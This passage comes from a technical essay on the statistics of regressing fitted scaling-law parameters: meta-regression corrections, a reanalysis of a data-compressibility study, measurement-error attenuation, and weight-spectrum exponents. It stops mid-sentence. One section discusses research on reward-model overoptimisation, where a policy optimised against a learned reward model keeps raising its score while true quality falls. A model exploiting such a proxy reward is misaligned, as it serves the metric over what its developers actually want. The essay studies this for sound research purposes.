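where x̄_w is the weighted mean of x. A conventional test divides the slope by √V and looks up the result in a normal distribution, as though τ² were known exactly. With five datasets it is barely known at all. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) tested such intervals by simulation for the simpler task of averaging a few clinical trials, and found that they often contained the true value much less often than they should.

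The Knapp-Hartung correction makes two changes. It multiplies V by

q = Σw_j r_j² / (k − 2)

where the r_j are now the residuals of the weighted fit, and it replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution on k − 2 degrees of freedom. If the weights describe the scatter correctly, q is close to 1. If the points are more scattered than the weights imply, q exceeds 1 and the interval widens. The t distribution matters more in small samples: with five datasets, a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the slope instead of 1.96.

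By chance, q can also fall well below 1. The corrected interval is then occasionally narrower than the conventional one, as Seide et al. (2018) point out in *Likelihood-based meta-analysis with few studies*. A modified version of the correction prevents q from going below 1. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, recommend that version, especially when studies are few and their standard errors differ. However, it can produce extremely long intervals when there are very few studies. Bayesian intervals are usually shorter, but with so little data they depend heavily on the prior for τ.

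If all the s_j are equal, the whole procedure reduces to ordinary least squares. Every weight is then 1/(τ̂² + s²), so the slope doesn't change. V is (τ̂² + s²)/Σ(x_j − x̄)², and multiplying it by q cancels the factor τ̂² + s² and leaves

Σr_j² / [(k − 2)Σ(x_j − x̄)²]

which is the squared standard error that any regression program prints. The test uses the same t distribution as well. Equal and independent first-stage errors therefore need no correction, even if nobody knows how large they are. The residuals already contain them.

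Meta-regression still assumes that the η_j are unrelated to x. Habibnia and Gendron (2025), in *Evaluating Meta-Regression Techniques*, warn that random effects rarely meet this condition. If complex texts also have larger vocabularies, and vocabulary affects the exponent, the slope for complexity will include part of the vocabulary effect. The estimates also need to be independent of each other. If they are not, for instance because two datasets overlap, the analyst can replace the separate s_j² with a full covariance matrix.

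### Fitting both stages together

Instead of passing estimates from one regression to the next, a researcher can fit a single hierarchical model to the losses of all the runs. Each dataset j keeps its own curve,

L = E_j + A_j/N^α_j + B_j/D^β_j + noise

but the model also assumes that the β_j are scattered around δ0 + δ1·x_j with variance τ². It estimates the curves and the line at the same time, by maximum likelihood or by Bayesian methods.

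Lewis and Linzer note that no joint estimator can do better than a regression on the true first-stage parameters. If s is a third of τ, knowing the exponents exactly would lower the standard error of δ1 by only about 5 percent, and a joint fit would lower it by less. When each dataset has enough runs to determine its own curve, the two-stage method is easier to check than a joint fit and almost as precise.

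A joint fit becomes worthwhile when there are many curves and the individual fits are poorly determined, as with dozens of datasets of five runs each. If these were fitted separately, some fits would put E at zero and others would fail. In a joint model, the well-determined datasets limit the plausible range of E and β for the rest. The joint model also avoids the weakest step of the two-stage method for scaling laws, which is summarising a long, curved region of plausible parameter values by a single standard error.

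The joint model requires more assumptions. If the exponents really fall into two clusters, a model that assumes one bell-shaped distribution will pull the clusters together. With only five datasets, the results will depend heavily on the prior for τ. The fitted β_j from the joint model should not be regressed on x again, because the model has already moved them towards the line and they lie closer to it than the data justify.

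### Compressibility and the exponents

Pandey asked whether scaling laws depend on the complexity of the training data. Real texts differ in many ways at once, so Pandey generated artificial ones from probabilistic context-free grammars, which build sentences by repeatedly replacing a category with a random choice of symbols and further categories. The simplest of the six grammars had 3 categories and 20 symbols, and the most complex had 100 categories and 2,000 symbols. Pandey measured complexity by compressing samples of each dataset with the program gzip and dividing the compressed size by the original size, so a high ratio means that the data are hard to compress.

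For each dataset, Pandey trained models of six sizes, from 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Fitting the Chinchilla formula to the final losses gave these values:

| Compression ratio | α | β | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.053 | 1.307 | −0.734 | 18.205 | 15.803 |
| 0.23 | 0.881 | 1.064 | −0.262 | 15.553 | 13.912 |
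| 0.32 | 0.930 | 0.597 | −1.446 | 16.236 | 8.829 |
| 0.45 | 0.882 | 0.596 | −1693.171 | 15.506 | 9.002 |
| 0.60 | 0.559 | 0.140 | 1.174 | 9.061 | 3.525 |

The entries for A, B and E make sense only as natural logarithms, because an irreducible loss cannot be −1,693. The fourth dataset's irreducible loss is then e^−1693, which is effectively zero, so the optimiser had pushed E to the lower end of its range.

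Pandey then regressed each parameter on the compression ratio. The slope was −0.87 for α (standard error 0.26, p = 0.043) and −2.34 for β (standard error 0.36, p = 0.008). Both are easy to reproduce from the table. Each regression fits two coefficients to five points, which leaves three degrees of freedom. On this evidence, both exponents fall as data get harder to compress, and β falls faster.

The paper gives no standard errors for the first-stage fits, but the scatter of the points about the fitted lines already includes any estimation error. The standard deviation of this scatter is 0.10 for α and 0.14 for β. If the errors were independent and about equal across datasets, the published p-values are still valid. Every dataset had the same grid of model sizes and token counts, so differences in the fitted range cannot have produced the trend.

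Measurement error in the compression ratios also matters little. The ratios listed with the grammars differ from those listed with the fits by 0.01 to 0.03, which is small compared with their range of 0.12 to 0.60. Errors of that size would shrink the slopes by about 1 percent.

The dependence on single datasets is more serious, particularly for α.

| Datasets | Slope for α (p-value) | Slope for β (p-value) |
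|---|---|---|
| All five | −0.87 (0.043) | −2.34 (0.008) |
| Without 0.12 | −0.88 (0.17) | −2.20 (0.06) |
| Without 0.45, where E is at its limit | −0.99 (0.04) | −2.45 (0.03) |
| Without 0.60 | −0.43 (0.25) | −2.34 (0.08) |

Leaving out the hardest dataset halves the slope for α, and chance could easily explain what remains. The slope for β hardly changes whichever dataset is left out. Its p-value rises, but losing one of three degrees of freedom would raise it even if the trend were perfectly stable.

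Robust standard errors don't help with so few points. Efron's version is 0.46 for α, nearly twice the ordinary standard error, and 0.20 for β, slightly more than half the ordinary one for β. The value for β is so low because the hardest dataset, which has the highest leverage, lies almost exactly on the fitted line.

Unequal first-stage errors could also change the result for α. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard error of α was 0.05 on the four easier datasets and 0.20 on the hardest. Hanushek's formula then gives τ̂² = 0.0026, or a real scatter of about 0.05, and the hardest dataset gets about an eighth as much weight as each of the others.

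| Method | Slope for α | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | −0.87 | 0.26 | 0.043 |
| Weights of 1/s_j², assuming no real scatter | −0.51 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Random effects, normal distribution | −0.56 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Random effects, Knapp-Hartung | −0.56 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Random effects, modified Knapp-Hartung | −0.56 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The naive weights give the smallest slope and p-value. The Knapp-Hartung correction barely changes the standard error here (q is 0.93), but the p-value triples because the test uses a t distribution instead of a normal one.

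Pandey also describes six datasets but reports only five fits. The missing fit appears to be for the grammar with a ratio of 0.51, which would have been the second-hardest dataset, in the region where the trend in α needs support. If its α had been 0.88, like that of the dataset at 0.45, the p-value for α would have risen to just above 0.05.

The published slope for E is 3.92 (p = 0.272). These numbers are reproducible only if the regression excludes the fourth row; with that row, the slope would be about −1,270. Excluding the row from the regression for E is sensible, but the other regressions still include the α and β from the same fit. As the table shows, removing them makes both slopes slightly steeper, so this inconsistency did not create the result.

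Five parameters also require five tests, and only B and β pass a threshold of 0.01, the usual 0.05 divided by five. These two results are not independent evidence, because B and β come from the same fits and their errors are correlated (A and α lie almost perfectly on a line). A single test of the paper's practical conclusion avoids this problem. Pandey argues that harder data call for spending more of a compute budget on data and less on model size. The exponent β/(α + β), which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute, is 0.55 for the easiest dataset and 0.20 for the hardest. Regressing this exponent on the compression ratio gives a slope of −0.72 (p = 0.02). Without the hardest dataset, the slope is −0.54 (p = 0.15).

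The most worrying objection is that α may contain systematic error. Models of every size started from the same learning rate, 0.00005. If the entries for A are logarithms, the smallest model's fitted penalty, A/N^α, is about 8 on four of the five datasets, no matter how much data it trains on. Yet guessing at random among the 20 symbols of the simplest grammar would give a loss of only about 3. The smallest models had probably hardly begun to learn, in which case α partly measures how slowly small models train at that learning rate. The same penalty is only 1.7 on the hardest dataset, which produces most of the trend in α. Because this error is related to x, it can create a slope. Neither meta-regression nor a joint fit would detect the error, but retraining the small models at a higher learning rate would.

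Pandey ran two further checks. In the first, four datasets had the same number of symbols but different rules, and the parameters still shifted with compressibility, which rules out vocabulary size as the explanation. In the second, three datasets had different rules but similar compression ratios, from 0.32 to 0.40, and the parameters did not shift meaningfully. The second check has little power because the main regression predicts a change in β of only 0.19 over that range, not much more than the scatter about the line.

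More datasets would resolve most of these problems. Pandey's program draws the rules of each grammar at random, so it could produce several grammars at every level of complexity. The spread of exponents within a level would then measure the combined real scatter and sampling error, with no need for first-stage standard errors. Each new grammar would require another 36 training runs, most of them small.

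The evidence supports a real decline in β across these artificial datasets, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for the slope of −3.5 to −1.2. The decline in α is unproven. Pandey estimates that adjusting for compressibility could save 24 percent of the compute needed to match StarCoder, a code-writing model. That estimate depends on both exponents and on the slopes carrying over from artificial grammars to real code.

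### Coefficients of reward-model overoptimisation

Second-stage regressions of this kind can also use other fitted coefficients as the outcome. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they fitted curves to it and studied how the coefficients depend on the size of the reward model.

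Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the "gold" scores instead. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model, using either best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

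Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's responses have moved from those of the original. The gold score R followed

R = d(u − v·d) for best-of-n

R = d(u − v·log d) for reinforcement learning

where u describes the initial gain and v the later decline. (Gao and colleagues write α and β for these coefficients, but they are not exponents.) For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in line with its logarithm, and v fell as size grew. For reinforcement learning, u was so nearly constant that Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value for all sizes, which gave a cleaner trend in v.

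The first-stage formula for best-of-n has good support. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it on new data with n up to 60,000. The second stage is harder to judge because the paper shows the coefficients in graphs, and its text gives no table of values, standard errors or count of the model sizes. Gao and colleagues also left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance and they were "off-trend". Near-chance accuracy is a fair reason to exclude a model, but being off-trend is not, because removing such points makes any trend look cleaner. Whatever the reason for the exclusion, the logarithmic trend has no support below 3 million parameters.

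Computing standard errors requires resampling whole prompts, because the method that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n computes the score at every n from the same pool of responses, so the points along a curve are not independent. The covariance of u and v also affects the uncertainty of the curve's predicted peak, u²/(4v). If each coefficient has an error of 5 percent and the errors are independent, the peak is uncertain by 11 percent. But u and v can rise together with little change to the curve, so their errors will usually be positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty of the peak falls to 6 percent. Fixing u for all sizes, as in the reinforcement-learning fits, introduces a shared error instead. If the common value is too high, every v will tend to be too high.

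Later work has tested the formulas more than the trends in their coefficients. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They used three model sizes and replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. If the data do not favor either formula, a trend in v is hard to interpret, because v means something different in each. Fitting a trend across three model sizes would also leave only one degree of freedom.

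Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, and reported that the coefficients followed a less clean pattern than they did with model size. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also studied the effect of the amount of preference data, but their outcome was the highest gold score that each reward model makes possible. Their theory predicts that this score grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For ten reward models with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) gave an R² of 0.992 and log M gave 0.990, and a paired test found no difference between them. For larger reward models trained on noise-free labels, the tests favoured √(log M).

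Each larger training set in that experiment contained all the smaller ones, so the ten peaks share some of their errors, and a curve through them will look smoother than if the models had been trained on independent sets. The maximum of a set of noisy scores also tends to be slightly too high, and this bias grows with the noise. If the noise changes with M, the bias can bend the fitted curve.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a regression directly on model size. They trained language models on creative writing with reward models that state their preferences in words, and rated the results with Elo scores, which summarise wins and losses as in chess. Across 16 combinations of model sizes and reward-model types, a regression with six coefficients explained 95.2 percent of the variance. For reward models that answer without writing out their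 reasoning, doubling the language model's size was associated with 176 more Elo points, and doubling the reward model's size with 136 more.

With 16 points and six coefficients, the adjusted R², which accounts for the number of coefficients, is still 93 percent. However, the design provides limited evidence for the slopes, because the language model varied in size only when paired with a 4-billion-parameter reward model, and the reward model only when paired with a 4-billion-parameter language model. The Elo scores are also estimates, and their errors are correlated because all 16 came from one joint fit to the same matches. Raychev and colleagues resampled the matches to get intervals for the differences between reward-model types, and some were wide, such as 158 to 573 for an advantage of 302 points. They note that these intervals leave out variation between training seeds, and they describe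 their size slopes as summaries of the experiments, not as predictions.

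## Regressions with the fitted exponent as the predictor

When the fitted exponent is the predictor instead of the outcome, its errors bias the slope as well as making it less precise.

### Why the slope shrinks

Let X be the true exponent, X̂ = X + e the fitted one, and Y = a + bX + ε the outcome. If e is classical error, meaning that it averages zero and is independent of both X and ε, attenuation shrinks the slope from b to λb, where λ is the reliability of the exponents. The line flattens because the error spreads the points horizontally with no matching vertical spread.

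Suppose the true slope is 1, the true exponents have a variance of 0.0125, each fitted exponent has a standard error of 0.10, and the outcomes scatter about the true line with a variance of 0.0125. The reliability λ is then 0.0125/0.0225, or 0.56. In this case, collecting more units makes the 95 percent interval for the slope less likely to contain the true slope. With 10 units, a typical interval runs from −0.10 to 1.21 and contains the true slope, but it runs from 0.38 to 0.73 with 100 units and from 0.50 to 0.61 with 1,000.

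The test of a zero slope remains valid, because if b is zero, λb is zero too, and a 5 percent test still rejects about 5 percent of the time. A significant slope is therefore evidence of a real relation, even though its estimated size is too small. But the test loses power, because the error multiplies the correlation between predictor and outcome by √λ. Detecting a weak relation takes about 1/λ times as many units, or 1.8 times as many in this example.

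These results assume that the error is classical. If a badly tuned training recipe distorts a model's exponent and also lowers its test score, e and ε are correlated, and the estimated slope can be nonzero even when the true slope is zero.

### Adding compute as a second predictor

Test scores also depend on training compute, so a careful researcher would control for it. Let Z be the logarithm of compute, known exactly, and let r be its correlation with the true exponent. Compute already accounts for part of the true variation in the exponents, and only the rest helps to estimate b. The noise is as large as before, so the reliability falls to

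λ* = λ(1 − r²)/(1 − λr²)

Suppose the fitted exponent has reliability λ = 0.56, and the true exponent has a correlation of r = 0.7 with compute. In a regression that includes both the fitted exponent and compute, the exponent's expected coefficient is then λ*b, where b is its true coefficient and λ* = 0.39. Compute picks up part of the lost effect, so its coefficient is off by (1 − λ*)·b·π, where π is the slope from regressing the true exponent on compute.

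Suppose the exponent and compute are each measured in units of their true standard deviation, and the true coefficients are 1 for the exponent and 0 for compute. The estimated coefficients converge to 0.39 for the exponent and 0.43 for compute. Compute gets the larger coefficient even though it has no effect of its own, and adding observations only makes that estimate look more certain. Testing whether the coefficient is zero is still valid for the exponent but not for compute.

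### An example with ten corpora

Barenholtz's ten exponents for the fading influence of earlier words have a reliability of about 0.56. Barenholtz does not use them to predict anything, but suppose another researcher regressed the benefit that language models get from longer contexts in each corpus on that corpus's exponent. If the true slope were −2, the estimate would tend to −1.1. A true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.45, which with ten points has a p-value of about 0.2.

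The value 0.56, calculated from a typical standard error, is slightly too high, because λ depends on the average of the squared standard errors, and a few large errors raise that average. Barenholtz reports a 95 percent bootstrap interval for each corpus, and dividing the interval's width by 3.92 gives an approximate standard error. The standard errors range from 0.05 for Russian talks to 0.18 for spontaneous English speech. Their mean square is 0.0124 and the variance of the ten exponents is 0.0242, so λ is 1 − 0.0124/0.0242, or 0.49.

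Ten corpora are too few to estimate λ precisely. The 95 percent interval for the total variance is roughly 0.011 to 0.081, so λ could be anywhere from zero to 0.85. A standard test for heterogeneity, which compares the spread of the exponents with their standard errors, gives p = 0.20. All ten corpora may therefore share one exponent, in which case the variation in the predictor would be pure noise. Barenholtz also finds only limited evidence of real differences between the corpora.

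Reducing the error before the second stage is better than correcting the slope afterwards. Barenholtz's method subtracts a baseline computed from one random shuffle of each passage. In a check on nine of the corpora, with at most 26 documents each, averaging over 20 shuffles lowered the standard deviation of the exponents from 0.23 to 0.11. Much of the original spread in this subset was therefore shuffling noise. Switching from perplexity to log-probability raised every exponent by about 0.14, which would leave the slope unchanged.

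### Dividing by the reliability

The oldest correction divides the estimated slope by λ. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, recommend it in the form

b̂ = Cov(Y, X̂)/(Var(X̂) − mean of s_i²)

where s_i is the standard error of unit i's exponent. The standard errors may differ between units, and the sampling errors need not follow a normal distribution. To get a confidence interval, the analyst resamples whole units (outcome, exponent and standard error together) and recomputes b̂ each time. Chen and colleagues also prove that, without stronger assumptions, every well-behaved estimator of b gives the same answer as this one in large samples.

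If λ were known exactly, the correction would multiply the slope and its standard error by the same factor and leave the p-value unchanged. In practice λ is an estimate, and its uncertainty usually makes the corrected slope less significant than the uncorrected one.

The formula can fail in small samples because its denominator is a difference between two similar numbers. With ten units and a true λ of 0.56, the denominator is negative about 9 percent of the time. In nearly a third of samples it is less than half its true value, and the correction multiplies the slope by at least 2.6 instead of 1.8. A researcher with ten datasets should report the slope for several plausible values of λ instead of one corrected number.

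The uncorrected slope is the right one for predicting a new model's test score from an exponent fitted in the same way, with the same amount of noise. The correction is for estimating how test scores relate to the true exponent.

### Deming and York regression

Deming regression, unlike ordinary least squares, allows for errors in both variables. It needs δ, the ratio of the outcome's error variance to the predictor's, and gives the slope

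[S_Y − δS_X + √((S_Y − δS_X)² + 4δC²)] / (2C)

where S_Y and S_X are the variances of the outcome and the fitted exponent, and C is their covariance. York regression, which geologists use to date rocks, allows every point to have its own two errors and a correlation between them.

Both methods assume that perfectly measured points would lie exactly on the line. Real datasets scatter around any trend even without measurement error, so an analyst who supplies only the measurement errors will overcorrect. In the example above, suppose the outcome's variance of 0.0125 about the line is 0.01 from real scatter and 0.0025 from measurement error. The table gives the slope that each method approaches as the number of units grows, when the true slope is 1.

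| Method | Information needed | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | None | 0.56 |
| Dividing by λ | Errors of the exponents | 1.00 |
| Deming, measurement errors only | Errors of the exponents and outcomes | 1.70 |
| Deming, real scatter included | The same, and the size of the real scatter | 1.00 |
| Instrumental variable | Two independent fits per unit | 1.00 |

The squared residuals from the overcorrected line are on average about 1.5 times as large as the measurement errors predict. This excess could reveal the overcorrection, but with ten points, chance alone often produces one as large. Dividing by λ avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing the size of the real scatter.

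If the standard errors are unknown but the error is classical, the true slope still lies between the ordinary estimate and the reverse-regression estimate, S_Y/C. In the example, these bounds are 0.56 and 2.0.

### Splitting the runs

An instrumental variable is a second variable that is correlated with the noisy predictor but not with its error. A second, independent estimate of the same exponent meets both conditions. The researcher divides each dataset's training runs into two groups, fits the law to each, and calculates

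Cov(Y, X̂₂)/Cov(X̂₁, X̂₂)

The errors of the two fits are independent, so they drop out of both covariances and the ratio tends to b. This requires no standard errors.

Yang and colleagues apply this idea to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They use one tree's prediction as the predictor and other trees' predictions as instruments. A single tree is less accurate than the whole forest, so the uncorrected bias is larger, but the other trees can be used to remove it. Splitting runs has the same drawback, because halving the runs roughly doubles the error variance, which in the example lowers the reliability of each fit from 0.56 to 0.38.

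Yang and colleagues screen their trees because in finite samples one tree's prediction can be correlated with another's error. Two halves of a scaling study can have the same problem if they share seeds or data order. Both halves should also cover the same range of scales, for instance by taking alternate runs, and each needs enough runs to determine the curve. Splitting does not remove systematic error, because a faulty learning rate that distorts a dataset's exponent distorts it equally in both halves, and the distortion is then counted as true variation.

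One version of this method uses the mean of a unit's other observations as the instrument for each observation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Devereux (2007) that, when the predictor is a simple average, this version gives exactly the same estimate as the classical correction. A fitted exponent is not an average of its runs, so for scaling laws the two methods agree only approximately.

An analyst who has only a published exponent X̂ and its standard error s can create two artificial estimates, X̂ + sW and X̂ − sW, where W is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If the original error is normal, the two new errors are independent, each with twice the original variance. Chen and colleagues use this method on data about teachers. It adds no information, but it lets the analyst use ordinary instrumental-variable software.

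### Regressing on shrunken estimates

Empirical Bayes methods replace each noisy estimate with a compromise between the estimate and the overall mean:

shrunken exponent = w_i·X̂_i + (1 − w_i)·mean, with w_i = τ²/(τ² + s_i²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true exponents. Among Barenholtz's corpora, τ² is about 0.012. The Turkish exponent, based on 12 documents, has a weight of 0.30 and moves from 0.75 to 0.95, while the Russian one, based on 60 documents, hardly moves from 1.02.

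Economists often use shrunken estimates as predictors, believing that shrinkage corrects attenuation. It does when all the standard errors are equal, because every weight is then λ and shrinkage compresses the predictor by exactly the factor needed to restore the slope.

Chen and colleagues show that, when the standard errors differ, two further conditions are needed, apart from special cases. The precision of an estimate must not predict the true value, and it must not predict the outcome once the true value is known. Scaling studies can easily violate the second condition. Suppose the outcome is how well a language model handles each language. A language with few documents has a noisy exponent estimate, and models may also handle it badly for lack of training text. The amount of shrinkage then helps predict the outcome, which biases the slope.

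In simulations based on 10,058 American neighbourhoods, Chen and colleagues gave precision a small effect on the outcome, much weaker than the true value's. Even so, the shrinkage method's mean squared error was about 78 times that of the classical correction.

They also compared the methods on 4,615 patent examiners, asking whether lenient examiners grant patents that get more citations or end up in court. One measure of leniency is the change in words per claim between the application and the granted patent, and another is the change in the number of claims. The table gives the slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

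| Predictor and outcome | Uncorrected | Shrunken estimates | Classical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per claim, citations | −3.31 (0.54) | −3.95 (0.61) | −3.90 (0.81) |
| Number of claims, citations | 2.92 (0.78) | 5.71 (1.11) | 4.31 (2.20) |
| Number of claims, litigation | 0.0027 (0.0010) | 0.0043 (0.0014) | 0.0039 (0.0016) |

In the second row, shrinkage gives a slope a third larger than the classical correction does, with half the standard error, so the ratio of slope to standard error is 5.1 instead of 2.0. Chen and colleagues regressed each outcome on the logarithm of s_i. They found a clear relation for citations but none for litigation, where the two methods nearly agree. Anyone considering shrunken exponents can run the same check.

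### Transformed exponents

Theories of scaling often relate a loss exponent to the dimension of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which examples vary. In *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026) convert four published exponents to dimensions with the formula d = 2/α.

| Domain | α | d = 2/α | Standard error of d if that of α is 0.005 |
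|---|---|---|---|
| Language, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | 0.076 | 26.3 | 1.7 |
| Language, Chinchilla | 0.35 | 5.7 | 0.08 |
| Video | 0.24 | 8.3 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 5.3 | 0.07 |

Miñoza and colleagues give no error bars and call the dimensions order-of-magnitude estimates. The last column is illustrative and assumes the same standard error for every exponent. Because d = 2/α, a small error s in α produces an error of about 2s/α² in d. The same error in α therefore produces an error in d about 25 times larger at α = 0.076 than at α = 0.38. In a regression on d, the first row would have both the largest error and by far the most leverage.

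The conversion also introduces a bias. The curve 1/α is steeper on the low side, so an underestimate of α raises d by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. On average

E[2/α̂] ≈ (2/α)(1 + s²/α²)

With α = 0.076 and s = 0.005, the bias is 0.11, much less than the standard error of 1.7. If s were 0.02, the standard error of the exponents in the Chinchilla refit, the bias would be about 1.8 and the standard error about 7. The approximation is already rough at s = 0.02, because the estimate of α can come close to zero, where d grows without bound.

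Converting the ends of the confidence interval for α gives a better interval for d than adding and subtracting two standard errors of d, because the conversion keeps the asymmetry. With s = 0.005, the interval for α runs from 0.066 to 0.086, which converts to an interval for d from 23.3 to 30.2.

A further transformation can greatly magnify the error in d. Miñoza and colleagues argue that halving a network's approximation error takes 2^d times as many neurons, which at d = 26.3 is a factor of about 83 million. Across the interval for d, that factor ranges from 10 million to 1.2 billion.

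The systematic error is even larger. The first two rows of the table both describe language, yet their dimensions differ by a factor of nearly five. Miñoza and colleagues attribute the high value to undertrained models. The older fit also omitted the irreducible loss term, which makes a fitted exponent smaller.

A logarithm is often the safest transformation for a second-stage regression. Since log d = log 2 − log α, the regression gives the same p-value with log α as with log d. The error in log α is about s/α, and its bias is half as large as the relative bias of 1/α. If theory requires 1/α as the predictor, one option is SIMEX, which adds more noise to the exponents and extrapolates back to zero noise.

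Sorting datasets into groups by their fitted exponent, such as "fast-scaling" for α above 0.3, is worse than using the exponent itself. Chen and colleagues prove that with a threshold predictor of this kind, reducing the uncertainty in the slope by a given factor can require exponentially more units, whatever the method, without strong assumptions about the distribution of true values. Even with 10,058 simulated units, sorting by the shrunken estimates gave badly biased slopes, and a more flexible method gave widely scattered ones.

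### Weight-matrix exponents and test accuracy

The best-known published law with a fitted exponent as the predictor concerns the weights of trained networks. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) asked whether people can tell how good a trained model is without its training or test data. They analysed hundreds of public models, mostly for images and language, and took the test accuracies from published reports.

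Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in the input. In trained networks a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and the upper part of their distribution roughly follows a power law,

density of eigenvalues at v ∝ v^−κ

(Martin and colleagues write α for κ, which is unrelated to the loss exponent.) They fitted κ by maximum likelihood and chose the lower cut-off that gave the closest fit to the data. In earlier work, nearly all values had fallen between 1.5 and 5. The theory behind the method predicts that better models have a smaller κ, meaning a heavier tail.

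To get one number per model, Martin and colleagues averaged κ·log v_max over the layers, where v_max is a layer's largest eigenvalue. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* had introduced this weighted exponent in 2019 and reported that smaller values went with better accuracy in nearly every class of model, with a few counterexamples. In the larger study, the weighted exponent better tracked differences among well-trained models of one architecture, while the plain average of κ was better at separating well-trained from poorly trained models.

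One of the regressions covers the VGG series of image classifiers, which have 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers, each with and without batch normalisation. Across these eight models, smaller weighted exponents went with higher accuracy, but the average of log v_max, which contains no fitted exponent, predicted accuracy best. This doesn't prove that the fitted exponent κ is irrelevant, because κ contains estimation error that makes it a weaker predictor, while the largest eigenvalue, v_max, is computed directly from the weights.

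The usual formula for the sampling error of κ is (κ − 1)/√k, where k is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. It assumes that the eigenvalues are independent draws, which is only roughly true. For one layer, the formula gives an error of 0.28 when κ = 3 and k = 50, and 1.1 when κ = 6 and k = 20. This fits Martin and colleagues' remark that their method works very well for exponents between 2 and 4 but is imprecise for larger ones. Averaging over 16 layers with independent errors of 0.28 lowers the error to 0.07. If the average exponents of the models in a series had a standard deviation of 0.2, λ would be about 0.88, so attenuation would be mild.

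Systematic error is a bigger threat. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that the fitted exponent depends on the shape of the matrix. The eigenvalues of a purely random matrix follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, a distribution that gets narrower as the matrix becomes more elongated. A narrow distribution has a steep tail, so the fit gives a large κ and the layer looks poorly trained.

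The size of this effect follows from the Marchenko-Pastur law. Hu and colleagues use the Hill estimator, which calculates κ from the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalues relative to a cut-off. Applied to the upper half of the eigenvalues of a large random matrix, the estimator gives about 2.1 if the matrix is square and about 3.8 if it has the proportions of 512 by 100, like the last layer of one of their image classifiers. This difference of 1.7 arises without any training and is about half the usual range for trained networks.

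Hu and colleagues' remedy is to cut every weight matrix into overlapping blocks with the same proportions, pool the blocks' eigenvalues, and fit κ to the pool. They tested it mainly by using the exponents to decide how to treat each layer. In one test they removed 80 percent of the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model, taking more from layers whose exponents suggested poor training. Using the corrected exponents lowered the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 96.0 to 79.4. This is good evidence that the correction ranks layers better, but it doesn't test the relation between exponents and accuracy across models.

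The shape bias could produce part of that relation in the VGG series. The eight layers that the 19-layer model adds to the 11-layer model all have equal numbers of input and output channels, so their weight matrices are square. If shape affects Martin and colleagues' estimator as it affects Hill's, adding these layers lowers the average κ regardless of what they have learned. Because deeper VGG models are also more accurate, the error in κ would then correlate with the outcome and push the slope in the direction the theory predicts.

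Dividing by λ would worsen this bias by enlarging a slope that is already too steep. Controlling for depth would help, but with eight models it would leave much less evidence for estimating the slope. Pooling architectures to get more models is also risky, because trends can reverse when groups are combined (Simpson's paradox). A more direct check is to refit the public models with blocks of fixed proportions, or to subtract from each layer's κ the value for a random matrix of the same shape, and then repeat the accuracy regression.

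## Regressing one fitted parameter on another from the same fit

When both variables in a regression come from the same fit, noise in that fit can create a relation between them. The clearest case in scaling laws is the coefficient A and the exponent α.

### Why the errors are linked

Suppose again that the analyst knows the irreducible loss. Let x be the natural logarithm of the model size and y the logarithm of the remaining loss, so that the law is a straight line,

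y = a − αx

with a = log A. A least-squares line always passes through the point of means (x̄, ȳ), so the two estimates satisfy

â = ȳ + α̂·x̄

If the runs have independent noise of equal size, the errors of ȳ and α̂ are independent. The covariance of the estimates then comes entirely from the second term:

cov(â, α̂) = x̄·var(α̂)

On average, an error of 0.01 in α̂ therefore comes with an error of 0.01·x̄ in â. If this line were fitted to many datasets with the same true law, the estimates would scatter along a line of slope x̄. The correlation between the two errors is x̄/√(x̄² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of x over the runs. For the six model sizes in Pandey's study of compressibility, x̄ is 17.7 and s is 2.0, which gives a correlation of 0.994.

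### The slope when both variables have linked errors

Let X and Y be the true parameters, b the true slope of Y on X, and s_X² and s_XY the variance of the error in X and its covariance with the error in Y. Kelly (2007), in *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data*, gives the slope that ordinary regression finds:

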